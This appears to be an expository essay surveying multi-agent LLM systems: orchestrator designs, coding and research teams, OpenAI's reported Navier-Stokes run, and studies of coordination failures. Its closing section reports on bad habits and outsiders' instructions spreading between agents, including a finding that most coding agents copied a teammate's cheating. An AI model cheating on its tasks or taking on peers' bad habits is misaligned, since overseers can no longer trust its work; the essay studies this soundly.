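Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes one such system, the basis of Claude's Research feature. A lead agent plans the work and saves its plan outside the context window, because the harness cuts off any history longer than 200,000 tokens. It then starts three to five subagents at once. Each searches in its own loop, often with several tool calls in parallel, and returns its findings to the lead agent, which either starts more subagents or finishes the report.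 Another agent then matches the report's claims to their sources.

Most of the early trouble came from vague prompts. When the lead agent delegated with short instructions like "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent studied the 2021 car chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. Anthropic then had the lead agent give every subagent an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits. One test task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The new prompt might give a subagent fifteen of these companies, ask for a list of names, point it to the companies' own websites, and tell it to ignore the other companies.

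The lead agent was also bad at judging how much work a question deserved. Early versions started 50 subagents for simple questions, so Anthropic wrote rules into the prompt:

| Question | Agents | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| A simple fact | 1 | 3 to 10 |
| A direct comparison | 2 to 4 | 10 to 15 each |
| Complex research | More than 10 | No fixed number, but clearly divided tasks |

Claude also improved text that other instances read. Anthropic had an agent try out a faulty tool dozens of times and rewrite the tool's description. Agents that used the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time.

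A system in which Claude Opus 4 directed subagents running on the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal test. Anthropic doesn't give the two scores, so this could be a rise from 20 to 38 or from 45 to 86. On a task that involved finding board members, the system succeeded, while the single agent failed after slow, sequential searches.

The multi-agent system also used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, while a single agent used about four times as many, so the team used nearly four times as many as the single agent. In Anthropic's analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic acknowledges that multi-agent systems work mainly because they "help spend enough tokens to solve the ...". It is therefore unclear how much of the 90.2% gain came from dividing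 the work and how much from using more tokens. Only a comparison with equal token use could settle this.

The lead agent also had to wait for every subagent in a batch to finish. It could not redirect one that was searching in the wrong place, and a single slow search held up the whole report.

### A bird that doesn't match the background

One day before Anthropic's post, Walden Yan of Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, published the opposite advice in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025). Yan wrote that some libraries, including AutoGen, promoted the wrong way of building agents.

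Yan gives the example of building a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. An orchestrator has one subagent build the background and another build the bird. The first misunderstands its task and produces scenery in the style of Super Mario Bros. The second makes a bird that doesn't look like part of a game and moves nothing like the original. The orchestrator then has to combine the two.

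Giving both subagents the original request would help with the misunderstanding, but the details that matter may be scattered over a long conversation. So Yan advised sharing an agent's full history instead of single messages. Even then, the bird and the background could have different visual styles, because neither subagent can see what the other is doing. Yan's second principle is that "actions carry implicit decisions", and conflicting decisions give bad results.

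The number of such decisions matters a great deal. If two subagents each settle ten unstated details, and have an independent 90% chance of agreeing on each, they agree on all ten with probability

```
0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%
```

Yan recommended a single agent with one continuous history and, for very long jobs, a separate model that compresses the history. Compression can also lose decisions, as happened with the deleted emails.

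The two companies disagreed less than a reader would guess from the titles. Anthropic's subagents only read and reported, so differences in style between their reports did little harm. Anthropic also warned that most coding work has fewer tasks that can truly be done in parallel than research does. Yan approved of the subagents in Claude Code, which at that time usually answered questions and never worked in parallel with the main agent.

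Ten months later, Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, reported that Cognition was using several agents successfully, mostly by letting only one of them write. A second agent reviews Devin's code and finds an average of two bugs per proposed change, about 58% of them severe. This works best when the reviewer hasn't seen the coding agent's history, which doesn't fit well with the earlier advice to share everything. Yan attributes this to the reviewer having a short context and having to work out what the program does from the code itself. Tsui's finding that models overlook errors in their own unfinished answers suggests another reason, since a fresh instance reads the code as someone else's.

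Cognition also tried letting a cheap model, SWE-1.5, consult an expensive one, but SWE-1.5 was too poor at identifying when it needed help and what to include in its request. Pairing Claude with GPT worked better, because each could hand over the kind of task the other did best.

In a third arrangement, a manager Devin divides a large job among child Devins, which do write code. The managers gave overly detailed instructions about code they barely knew and assumed the children knew things that only the managers knew. By default, the children didn't report discoveries that affected the others' work. Yan attributes this last failure to the models' training, which hadn't included settings where such messages were necessary.

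### Training a model to delegate

The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its model Kimi K2.5 to direct subagents. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) calls it the most openly documented industrial example of a trained orchestrator, although Moonshot hasn't published enough for others to repeat the training. In *Kimi K2.5*, Moonshot gives the model's limits as 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps.

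The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a method in which an orchestrator model starts subagents and gives them tasks, and reinforcement learning rewards it for good results. Training changes only the orchestrator. The subagents are frozen copies of earlier versions of the model, and the training treats their reports like any other observation. One reason for freezing the subagents is that a correct final answer doesn't mean every subagent did well, so it is hard to decide which of them deserves the reward.

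Two things went wrong when the reward depended only on the result or on the amount of parallel work. An orchestrator might do everything itself, which the report calls serial collapse. If it earned a reward for starting subagents, it might start many without dividing the task in any useful way. Moonshot therefore added up three rewards:

```
reward = λ₁ × (reward for starting subagents)
       + λ₂ × (reward for subtasks completed)
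       + quality of the final result
```

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrank to zero during training, so by the end only the result counted.

Moonshot also limited the time a run could take, and measured that time in what it calls critical steps. The work proceeds in stages, and each stage takes as long as its slowest subagent:

```
critical steps = sum over stages of (orchestrator's steps + longest subagent's steps)
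```

Suppose a job needs 60 steps and the orchestrator takes one step to hand it out. If three subagents take 40, 10 and 10 steps, the stage counts as 41 steps. If they take 20 each, it counts as 21. Starting thirty more subagents with trivial tasks wouldn't reduce the count, so the orchestrator gains only by dividing the work evenly.

None of the training prompts told the model to use subagents. Moonshot instead chose tasks, such as reading many documents or downloading large numbers of files, that a single agent could hardly finish within the limits. The results were as follows:

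| Test | Kimi K2.5 alone | With subagents |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch (collecting many items from the web) | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's own test | 41.6% | 58.3% |

The third test consists of tasks that suit parallel work. On BrowseComp, the subagents' gain was 17.8 points, but only 3.5 points when compared with a single Kimi K2.5 that discarded its accumulated history when it grew too long, which scored 74.9%. Much of the subagents' benefit on BrowseComp may therefore have come from keeping each context short. The team also saved time on WideSearch, where it reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast as the single agent.

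Running more subagents doesn't always save more time. In *SwarmBench* (2026), which tests models as orchestrators, Kimi K2.5 kept the most subagents running at once but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. *SwarmBench* concludes that an orchestrator has to avoid needless waiting and repeated work.

### Sixteen instances write a compiler

Anthropic had been cautious about coding in 2025, but in February 2026 one of its researchers, Carlini, published *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. In the experiment, 16 instances of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a processor can run.

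There was no orchestrator. Each instance ran in a loop like Huntley's, with a fresh session each time. An instance claimed a task, such as parsing "if" statements, by writing a small file named after the task. If two instances claimed the same task, Git forced the second to pick another. After doing the work, an instance merged it with the others' changes and deleted the file.

Working in parallel went well while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each instance could fix a different one. Then the instances tried to compile Linux, which is effectively one enormous test. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's fixes.

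Carlini solved the problem with a script that compiled most of the Linux files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random remainder with Claude's compiler. If Linux then worked, the bug was not in those remaining files. If it failed, the script could narrow the search by switching more files to GCC. This let each instance look for different bugs in different files.

Over two weeks, the instances used two billion input tokens and produced 140 million output tokens in nearly 2,000 sessions. The total cost was just under $20,000, or about $10 per session. The compiler has 100,000 lines, builds a working version of Linux for three kinds of processor, and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. It still relies on GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on PC processors, and the code it generates runs more slowly than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. Towards the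 end of the project, new features kept breaking old ones. In *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026), the compiler expert Chris Lattner seems generally impressed with the code.

Nobody assigned the individual tasks, but Carlini did much of an orchestrator's work in advance. He wrote the tests that determined what was left to do, and he gave some instances standing jobs such as removing duplicate code or criticising the design. Yan's objection also applies less to this project, because a C compiler leaves fewer details open than a game does. Yan makes a similar point, that the compiler and other large demonstrations had a simple test of success that most real software lacks.

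### Planners and workers at Cursor

Cursor, which makes a code editor, tried a similar system of equal agents and abandoned it. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how agents claimed tasks in a shared file, with a lock that let only one agent change the file at a time. Agents held the lock too long, failed to release it, or changed the file without it. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three because they spent most of their time waiting.

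Carlini's locks probably worked better because each covered one task, so an instance that found a task taken could choose another. At Cursor, every agent needed the same file. But the agents still made little progress after Lin replaced the lock with a rule that rejected only outdated changes. With nobody in charge, they made small, safe edits and avoided the hard problems.

Cursor then divided the roles. Planners explore the code, create tasks, and can start more planners for particular areas. Each worker completes one task without coordinating with the others. At the end of every cycle, a judge decides whether to continue, and the next cycle starts with fresh contexts. Lin also tried an agent that checked and combined all the work, but removed it because it became a bottleneck and the workers could resolve conflicts themselves.

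In one test, hundreds of worker agents spent nearly a week building a web browser and wrote over a million lines of code. In another, agents converted Cursor's own code from one web framework to another over more than three weeks, adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000. The result passed Cursor's automated checks but still needed careful human review. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes a later harness for thousands of agents and says that Cursor never intended the browser for outside use.

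A newer version separates the roles more strictly. According to The Decoder, its planners never write code and its workers never plan, which lets Cursor use a leading model for planning and cheaper ones for the rest. Each worker's context then contains only its own task. Having the strong model plan first seems safer than Yan's arrangement with SWE-1.5, in which the cheap model determined when to call a stronger one.

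### Ten thousand agents and a fluid

The largest of these teams solved a famous problem in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid of constant density, they are

```
∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∆u + f
∇ · u = 0
```

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity at each point, *p* its pressure, ν its viscosity (internal friction) and *f* any outside force. The first equation is Newton's second law, and the second equation means that the fluid doesn't compress. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time.

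OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that the company's agents had proved that a fluid's speed can grow without limit while its energy stays finite. In their proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest, and a vortex forms that spirals inwards, stretching and shrinking as it speeds up.

Rearranging the first equation helps to explain the difficulty:

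```
f = ∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u + ∇p − ν∆u
```

A mathematician can choose a motion first and then calculate the force it requires. But if the speed grows without limit, the terms on the right normally do too, and the force is no longer smooth. The proof needed a motion whose enormous terms cancel almost exactly.

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa pioneered this approach. By 2023, they had combined an infinite series of smooth flows to produce such a breakdown in a version of the Euler equations, which are the same equations without viscosity. However, the force in their version was not smooth. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI's result relied heavily on their work.

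### What people decided

OpenAI started the run on 1 September after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Clay Institute's prize problems. It used a new internal model, considerably stronger than GPT-6 Astra, to work on all the open prize problems and some others. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI divided them into groups, and each agent could message only others in its group.

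People chose the problems and the wording. The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions, two of which ask for a proof that flows stay smooth and two for a proof that they can break down. OpenAI assigned the two kinds of proof to different groups, so no group had to guess which was true. It also assigned easier problems, including one about the Euler equations without any outside force, which nearly 100 agents solved in about 50 hours.

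This led OpenAI's staff to judge that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising problem. They moved agents to it from the other prize problems, put the Euler solution in their prompts, and encouraged different groups to try different approaches. They also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model when it became available.

After some time, OpenAI used Codex to gather the most useful ideas from each group and wrote them into new prompts for the other groups, including the one that found the proof. This resembled a debate between groups in which Codex selected what each group read.

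The proof arrived about 88 hours after the first agents started. The winning group had about 10,000 agents running at once, and the work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens:

```
2,700,000 / 10,000        = 270 messages per agent
130,000,000,000 / 10,000  = 13 million output tokens per agent
```

These averages are rough, because the totals appear to cover all the groups that worked on Navier–Stokes, while 10,000 is the size of only one group. The agents produced about 48,000 output tokens for each message they sent, so they probably did far more work on their own than talking. Thirteen million tokens would fill a million-token context window 13 times, so most agents must have used compaction, restarts or something similar, unless the internal model has a much larger window.

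Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculates that the 300 billion output tokens for all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At the same rate, Navier–Stokes alone would cost $6.5 million, which fits the estimate of "several million dollars" that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI gave to Quanta Magazine.

### What Lean checked

GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. People could then know that the argument was valid without reading the agents' 2.7 million messages or trusting any of the agents. They still had to confirm that the statement in Lean meant the same as the Clay Institute's problem, because Lean only checks whether a proof establishes the statement it is given. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told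 Quanta Magazine that he was "thrilled that the problem was solved".

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been using AI tools, including Codex, on closely related problems. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had learned of their approach and whether their private Codex material had played a role. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before its release, and acknowledges that their result on the Euler equations with an outside force came first. But it says it can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

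### Can agents organise themselves?

In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026), who teaches managers, takes the Navier–Stokes run as evidence against his earlier view that people would have to design groups of agents carefully, much as they build companies, and that working out how would take time. He now thinks that agents can do this themselves. He says OpenAI supplied only a few groups, one change of direction, and Codex to pass on the best ideas. He connects this with the "bitter lesson", the observation that larger and better-trained systems keep overtaking hand-designed methods.

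People gave the team of 10,000 agents little direction, and no manager could have assigned all its work in 88 hours. But the few decisions people made were important. They separated the agents looking for a proof from those looking for a counterexample, moved effort to the most promising problem, and spread ideas between groups. Without a run that lacked these interventions, we can't tell how much they affected the result. OpenAI also doesn't explain in its account how the agents within a group divided their work. They may have worked as equals, or some may have become planners for the rest.

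Cursor's agents avoided hard tasks until Cursor separated planners from workers, which is evidence against leaving everything to the agents. However, those agents ran on much weaker models than OpenAI's, so the result may already be out of date. Yan's judgement in April 2026 that unstructured swarms were "mostly a distraction" may be out of date too. Kimi K2.5 partly supports Mollick, because it learned when to delegate instead of following rules for each kind of question, but it did so only after people had designed rewards to stop it from working alone or starting pointless subagents.

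An experiment by Pal, Wang and Buehler provides better evidence that roles can arise without anyone assigning them. Downes (2026), in *SwarmWorld*, summarises how agents in a shared simulated world became explorers, builders, maintainers and go-betweens. Interaction helped most when the agents had to build up and maintain a body of technology, and less when they only had to find one record-breaking object. A long proof is arguably closer to the first kind of task, because later parts depend on earlier ones.

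Mollick seems right that detailed instructions about who does what are becoming less necessary, at least for goals that software can check. It is less clear whether agents can choose a goal or decide when to abandon it, because OpenAI's staff did both. Thomas Davenport, who also writes about business and AI, accepts that swarms of this size work but wants to outlaw them because people can't keep track of what the agents do (Davenport (2026), in *It’s the Agents, Stupid!*).

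A few extra sentences in a prompt can considerably change how the agents are organised. When Mollick asked Codex to brainstorm ideas for a post and choose one, it started three agents. When he added a few sentences describing teams of brainstormers, researchers and readers, it started thirteen. He doesn't report whether the thirteen agents chose a better idea.

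## When more instances help and when they hurt

Mollick's thirteen agents presumably used more tokens than his first three. If they had found a better idea, the extra tokens might have been the reason, rather than the extra agents. Extra tokens might also explain the gains of Anthropic's research system.

Teams often also get more information than a single agent. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, cite an argument by Ao and colleagues that if a team has more tools, retrieved text or context than the system it is compared with, "any observed gain may reflect added information rather than improved delegation". If three agents read ten web pages each and a single agent reads ten, a better report from the team is weak evidence that teamwork helped.

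Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, of the company Devnull, gave five arrangements of Claude Opus 4.6 the same tools and prompt template and had them forecast the outcomes of 100 prediction-market questions. After a correction for the number of comparisons, no two arrangements differed significantly. But 100 questions are too few to detect small differences, and the arrangements still used different amounts of compute.

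### Five architectures, six kinds of work

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in five architectures on six sets of tasks. Anthropic withdrew one model before they ran the last two sets, which left 260 combinations.

| Architecture | How it works | Average success | Average turns |
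|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One loop | 46.6% | 7.2 |
| Independent | Three agents without contact; the harness joins their outputs | 37.0% | 11.4 |
| Decentralised | Three agents debate for three rounds | 47.7% | 26.1 |
| Centralised | An orchestrator directs three subagents | 46.3% | 27.7 |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator, plus some messages between subagents | 45.2% | 44.3 |

The study describes compute as matched because each team member got fewer steps than a single agent, but the match was loose. A single agent could take ten steps, while three debating agents, each with three steps per round for three rounds, could take 27 in total. In practice, the teams took 1.6 to 6.2 times as many turns as the single agent. This extra work may explain why some teams beat the single agent, though other teams lost despite it.

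The results differ greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. The changes below are relative to the single agent's score, so +80.8% means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Tasks | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| Finding facts on the web | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| Office work with 16 tools | 62.9% | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
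| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralised, −19.2% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

Transcripts from the top and bottom rows suggest why. For a financial question, one agent could read the news, another could read the company's filings, and a third could assess the effect on operations. A single agent did these tasks one after another and covered less. In Minecraft, a single agent made a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, putting the blocks on the crafting grid, and crafting the wall. The centralised team gave one agent the recipe and had another check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent, which did the crafting, was needed.

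The independent team did badly partly because the harness joined its three outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. The result therefore isn't evidence against majority voting.

Kim and colleagues also mixed strong and weak models from the same company on the web questions. In all three centralised pairings, the team did better when the strong model served as the subagents than when it served as the orchestrator. Cursor does the opposite, using a leading model to plan and cheaper ones to do the work. But the gains in Kim's tests were only two to five questions in a hundred, and looking up facts probably takes less planning than building software.

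### Is there a limit at 45%?

The best-known claim of the study is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45% of the tasks. The figure comes from a regression, a formula that predicts each score from the model's ability, the number of tools and agents, and measures of how the agents coordinated. In that formula, the benefit of adding agents is proportional to

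```
0.040 − 0.236 × z
```

where *z* is the single agent's score, counted in standard deviations above the average. The benefit reaches zero at *z* = 0.040/0.236 = 0.17, which corresponds to about 45%.

This limit is much less exact than it looks. The 95% confidence interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155, which alone means the crossing point could be anywhere from −0.31 to 0.66. The second number is significant (p = 0.004) only if all 260 combinations are treated as independent. When Kim and colleagues accounted for the combinations coming from just six sets of tasks, p rose to 0.105.

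They nevertheless call the limit their most robust finding, because the single agent's score stays significant under the stricter test. But that only shows that scores are higher on tasks where a single agent also scores higher, which would be true with or without a limit. Their results also include exceptions. Debate helped with office work, where the single agent scored well above 45%, and an orchestrator hurt on command-line tasks, where the single agent scored well below it. The possible gain from a team does shrink as the single agent improves, since an agent that succeeds 90% of the time leaves only ten points to gain. That is useful as a rule of thumb, but a single-agent score of 44% rather than 46% is not a good reason to choose a team.

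The regression explains about 37% of the variation in scores not used to fit it (a cross-validated R² of 0.373). A version with only the model's ability, the tools and the number of agents explains 36%, so the measures of coordination add very little. The full regression still picked the best architecture for 87% of the combinations held back for testing. For three newer models, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3.0, it wrongly predicted that the hybrid team would do best on the web questions.

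### What an error amplification of 17.2 means

Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised ones only 4.4 times. These numbers are easy to misread. They estimate, from the tokens in the transcripts, how much extra work failures of coordination cause. For the number of failed tasks, the average success rates give

```
independent:   (1 − 0.370) / (1 − 0.466) = 1.18
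centralised:   (1 − 0.463) / (1 − 0.466) = 1.01
```

So independent teams failed 18% more often than a single agent, not 17 times as often.

In the regression, error amplification had no significant effect of its own (p = 0.66), but this is weak evidence against such an effect. The researchers used one value per architecture for all six sets of tasks, and with only five values, a regression can hardly separate error amplification from other differences between the architectures.

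The rates of specific mistakes are more informative. An orchestrator reduced forgotten context to 8.3% of cases, from 15.8–25.2% for single agents. Coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, rose from 1.8% of cases with an orchestrator alone to 12.4% when the subagents could also message each other.

### Sorting failures by cause

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, looked for the causes of such failures. Human experts read about 150 transcripts and listed 14 types of failure, refining the list until their agreement on how to apply it reached 0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model then labelled the rest of the collection, which holds 1,642 transcripts in total from seven frameworks, according to Ishfaq and Melo (2026) in *ToMAS*. The list is called MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy)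 and has three groups.

The first category of failure is system design, which includes failures to follow the specification. Someone asked ChatDev for a chess game in which players type moves in standard notation, such as Qd4, and got one that takes pairs of coordinates. The second is misalignment between agents. In an example from Ishfaq and Melo, a coder instance wrote a cron schedule with a time like 09:00 in the hour field, which takes only a whole number from 0 to 23. The tester checked the schedule's behaviour but not its format. The third is verification. ChatDev's reviewer checked that a chess program compiled, but not that it followed the rules of chess.

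In their summary, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov attribute 79% of the failures to specification and coordination rather than to the limits of the models. That division is doubtful, because the request for standard chess notation was clear and a stronger model might have followed it.

"Misalignment between agents" is also a broad label. Ishfaq and Melo reviewed 242 transcripts with that label and found 39 cases where one agent overlooked what another knew or needed and a better action was identifiable.

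### Errors in debates that end well

Listing the errors in failed runs can't show which ones matter, because successful runs may contain the same errors. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (October 2026), Pitre, Hou and colleagues compared failed and successful debates. They ran 7,300 debates between open-weight models, some with only three billion parameters, and classified 3,211 that ended in a wrong answer after more than one round. They then examined 500 that ended correctly and found at least one error in 91.2% of them.

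| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Poor coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Failing to correct a mistake | 37% | 94% |

Pitre and colleagues conclude that good and bad debates differ more in whether the agents recover from their mistakes than in how many they make. The last row is weaker evidence than it seems, because a debate that ends in a wrong answer has almost by definition failed to correct something. The labelling may also have widened the gap, because the model that labelled the successful debates didn't know how they ended, while the labels for the failed ones came from summaries of the failure. The equal rates of faulty reasoning are more surprising and harder to explain away.

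Going from three agents to seven didn't significantly reduce failures. Reasoning errors became rarer, but groups more often overruled a minority that had the right answer. Giving the agents a search tool helped far more, cutting the failure rate on questions that need several facts from 74.6% to 36.4%.

Based on the published shares, about a third of the debating groups that started with a wrong majority ended up right, while only about 9% of those that started right ended up wrong. On ethical questions, groups were more likely to go wrong (17%) than to recover (11%). Some agents also gathered new evidence between rounds, so discussion alone doesn't explain the recoveries.

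### Two halves of a maze

In a debate every agent sees the whole question. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, published in August, split the question in two. In one task, two instances each see about half the cells of a maze and have to agree on a route. The 32 tasks also include family trees and timetables, and nearly all are easy for one model that sees everything. The tax is the difference:

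```
tax = score of one instance with the whole task
    − score of two instances with half each
```

To separate reasoning from conversation, the researchers also gave both halves, still unmerged, to a single instance. These are the average scores of 11 models:

| | Spatial tasks | Relations | Puzzles with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| One instance, whole task | 0.748 | 0.897 | 0.867 |
| One instance, two halves | 0.699 | 0.869 | 0.841 |
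| Two instances, half each | 0.426 | 0.697 | 0.738 |

On the spatial tasks, combining the halves lowered performance by 0.049, and having to do so in conversation lowered it by another 0.273, which is 85% of the total drop. Each half fits easily into one message, so the pairs could have avoided most of this drop by having one instance send its half and the other solve the task.

Instead, they often acted carelessly. In a street-map task, a Claude Sonnet 4.5 instance listed its walls with rows and columns swapped. Its partner had no walls in its own view and didn't question the list, so the pair planned a route around walls that weren't there. A DeepSeek instance drew a combined map with a cell marked as a wall, proposed a route through that cell, and ended the conversation in the same message.

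Sun and colleagues added four instructions to the prompt: name the source of every fact, ask the partner a specific question, write out the combined information before proposing an answer, and recompute an answer before accepting it. This recovered about 38% of the tax, give or take 14 points, and made conversations slightly shorter on average. A few added sentences wouldn't help this much if the problem were that the models couldn't reason well enough.

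Models also lose less from working with a partner as they improve. The weakest models lost about half their score. GPT-5 scored 99% alone and 93% with a copy of itself, but only 71% to 76% with the much weaker GPT-4.1 nano.

One instance could do these tasks alone, so a pair had almost nothing to gain. The experiment therefore measures the downsides of cooperation and leaves out tasks that are too large for one context or that several agents would finish sooner.

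### A theory of when to add agents

In *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, Liu, Kong and Pei (2026) mathematically weigh the benefits of using more agents against the drawbacks. They ask when a fixed budget achieves more if it is divided among many agents than if it all goes to one.

Take a parallel task first, a yes-or-no question that many agents answer separately. They vote in groups of three, the winning answers go into a second round of votes in threes, and so on. The theory measures an agent's bias, its lead over guessing, as twice its accuracy minus one, so an accuracy of 55% gives a bias of 0.10. While the bias is small, each layer of voting multiplies it by about

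```
α = γ × (ρ + 1.5 × (1 − ρ))
```

Here γ is the reliability of the messages and ρ is the correlation between the agents' mistakes. If one message in twenty arrives with its meaning reversed, γ is 0.9. With ρ at 0.2, α is then 1.26, and 27 agents in three layers raise accuracy from 55% for a single agent to 59.9%. With ρ at 0.8, α is 0.99, and the same 27 agents reach only 54.8%, slightly worse than one agent alone. When α is below one, each added layer lowers accuracy, and this sudden change is the "phase transition" in the paper's title.

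The alternative is to give one agent 27 times the compute. The theory assumes that an agent's bias grows with compute raised to some power β:

```
β = 0.1:   0.10 × 27^0.1 = 0.139, an accuracy of 57.0%
β = 0.3:   0.10 × 27^0.3 = 0.269, an accuracy of 63.4%
```

The team's 59.9% is higher than the first and lower than the second. In general, the team does better if β is below log α / log 3, which is 0.21 here. The example ignores the compute that messages use, which would lower that limit.

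For a sequential task, suppose each agent passes its result to the next and nobody adds new information. Every handoff multiplies the bias by γ. An answer that is right 90% of the time has a bias of 0.8, and after ten handoffs

```
0.8 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.279, an accuracy of 64%
```

A single agent that kept the job would still be right 90% of the time.

The theory gets the direction right for the two extremes in Kim and colleagues' results, gains on financial analysis and losses in Minecraft, but neither task closely matches the setup it describes. The financial agents read different documents and didn't vote on the same question, and the Minecraft agents could see the state of the game themselves instead of relying on a chain of messages. Without measured values of β, γ and ρ for these tasks, the theory offers a reason for the results but can't predict their size. Liu and colleagues tested their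 formulas mainly in simulations that follow the same assumptions.

An ideal decision-maker who reads every agent's full output provably does at least as well as one who reads summaries. For such a reader, layers of agents make sense only because context windows are limited. An orchestrator with a million-token window can read 100 reports of 10,000 tokens each, but with 10,000 agents it can read only 100 tokens from each. In Chroma's experiments, real models missed more as the prompt grew, so summaries may help well before the window is full.

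### From nine agents to ten thousand

The largest teams that Kim and colleagues tried had nine agents, and nobody had trained the models for the work. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents and then got worse. The number of turns grew faster than the number of agents *n*:

```
turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724
```

This gives 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. The researchers infer a "hard resource ceiling" at three or four agents, beyond which each agent has too few tokens left for reasoning.

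The ceiling depends on the budget, which averaged about 4,800 reasoning tokens per task. The agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run produced roughly 13 million output tokens each. For 10,000 agents, the formula gives about 21 million turns, or 2,100 per agent, which would leave about 6,000 tokens per turn. The curve is unreliable that far beyond its data, but even taken at face value it doesn't rule out large teams with large budgets. Kim and colleagues leave open whether bigger groups might begin to specialise on their own.

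A right answer that is easy to recognise also favours a large team. When a group decides by majority, one correct agent among seven usually loses. When the agents are looking for a proof, one may be enough. If each of 10,000 agents independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the key idea, the chance that at least one did would be

```
1 − 0.9999^10,000 = 63%
```

Most of the debates that Pitre and colleagues studied had no such check, so their results probably apply better to large teams that write reports or give advice than to teams that write proofs or code with good tests.

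The evidence on newer and better-trained models is mixed. On the web questions, the best team beat the single agent by 39% and 41% with the two Gemini 3.0 models, but by only 7% with GPT-5.2. All three models had similar general ability, and the gain was smallest where the single agent was strongest. Training models to work in teams, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2.5, may also reduce the overhead of working together.

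None of this shows how much 10,000 agents gain from talking to each other, since independent attempts would also produce the 63% above. Measuring that gain would require a comparison run that uses the same 130 billion tokens on agents that can't communicate.

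## What spreads from one instance to another

When one instance's output enters another's context, it can carry mistakes, bad habits or an outsider's instructions as well as good ideas. Even in conversations between two instances, each model tends to move the conversation towards the kind of ending it usually reaches. In a larger group, the instance that receives the text can also pass it on to others.

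A model can use the same text in three ways. Suppose a coding agent notes in a shared file that it skipped the slow tests. The next agent may take the note as information (nobody has run those tests), as an example (agents on this project skip them) or as an instruction (skip them). Information, examples and instructions all reach the model as tokens in a prompt, so how the model takes the note depends on the wording, the rest of the context and the model's training.

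### More than one new agent on average

Suppose an agent that has picked something up meets *k* others, and each of them takes it up and passes it on with probability *p*. The average number of new carriers per carrier is

```
R = k × p
```

With six contacts and a *p* of 0.20, R is 1.2, and the twentieth round of transmission produces an average of 1.2²⁰ ≈ 38 new carriers. With a *p* of 0.15, R is 0.9, the twentieth round produces an average of 0.12 new carriers, and the spread reaches about ten agents in total, including the first. *Mind Viruses* (2026), a study of ideas that spread between agents, states the equivalent rule that an idea tends to spread if agents meet more than 1/*p* others.

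An average above one doesn't guarantee an outbreak. When R is 1.2, the first agent passes nothing on 26% of the time (0.8⁶), and about 63% of starts eventually die out. Five independent starts would all die out only about 10% of the time. Growth also slows once most of an agent's contacts are already carriers.

### An accepted shortcut

Vaid reported in November 2026 that 94% of coding agents that saw a teammate's cheating accepted then cheated themselves, compared with 4% of agents that saw only honest work.

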